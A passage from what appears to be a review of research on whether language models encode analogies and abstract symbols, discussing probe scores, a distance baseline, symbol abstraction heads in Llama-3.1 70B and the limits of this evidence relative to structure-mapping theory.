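| Stories with the same proverb | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

McGovern and colleagues interpret the first row as evidence that the small model encodes parallels that it can't report when asked, but the distance between lines is a simpler explanation for much of the gap. Parallel lines tend to be close together in a sermon, and a program that ranked candidates only by their distance from the given line scored 0.98, better than any probe. The vectors came from a pass through the whole sermon, so they could easily reflect this distance, whereas the prompts gave the candidates in random order to remove the clue.

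The scores for stories don't support the paper's title either, since the probe and the prompted model did equally badly. The prompted Llama models ranked a correct story above an incorrect one less than half the time, so a score of 0.35 is probably close to what guessing would give. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better, but the researchers couldn't probe them because their weights aren't public.

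### Training can produce structure

Learning from many problems can give a system a procedure that computes over structured representations, so the two accounts are compatible. Llama-3.1 70B learned from text, without a list of entities or relations, yet its attention heads assign abstract labels to arbitrary fragments and use those labels to find the answer.

Yang and colleagues point out that this gives each side of an old debate some support. Llama developed something like symbols in training, which counts against the view that they have to be built in from the start. The GPT-2 models, which mostly lacked these heads, did badly, which supports the view that abstract reasoning needs symbols of some kind.

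The internal evidence is less informative about how much practice is necessary. Li and Webb's networks needed at least tens of thousands of different problems to form variables for two rules. Examining Llama's attention heads can't show how many such patterns appeared in its training data. Unlike memorised answers, a procedure that works on variables can handle fragments that are new to the pattern, but the network may still have needed massive practice to acquire it.

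The structure researchers have found is also much simpler than the descriptions SME uses. Knowing that the first and third items match is enough for ABA, whereas the comparison between the atom and the solar system depends on a cause that links several relations. None of these experiments tested whether a network is more likely to map connected systems of relations than isolated relations, as Gentner's systematicity principle requires.

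Yang and colleagues did not look inside the models on the problems language models did worst on, such as letter strings in a scrambled alphabet or matrices with the blank in an unusual place. Patching could help locate the errors on these problems. If the symbol abstraction heads still produced the right labels when the answer was wrong, the error would come from a later step, such as counting through the alphabet, rather than from finding the relation.
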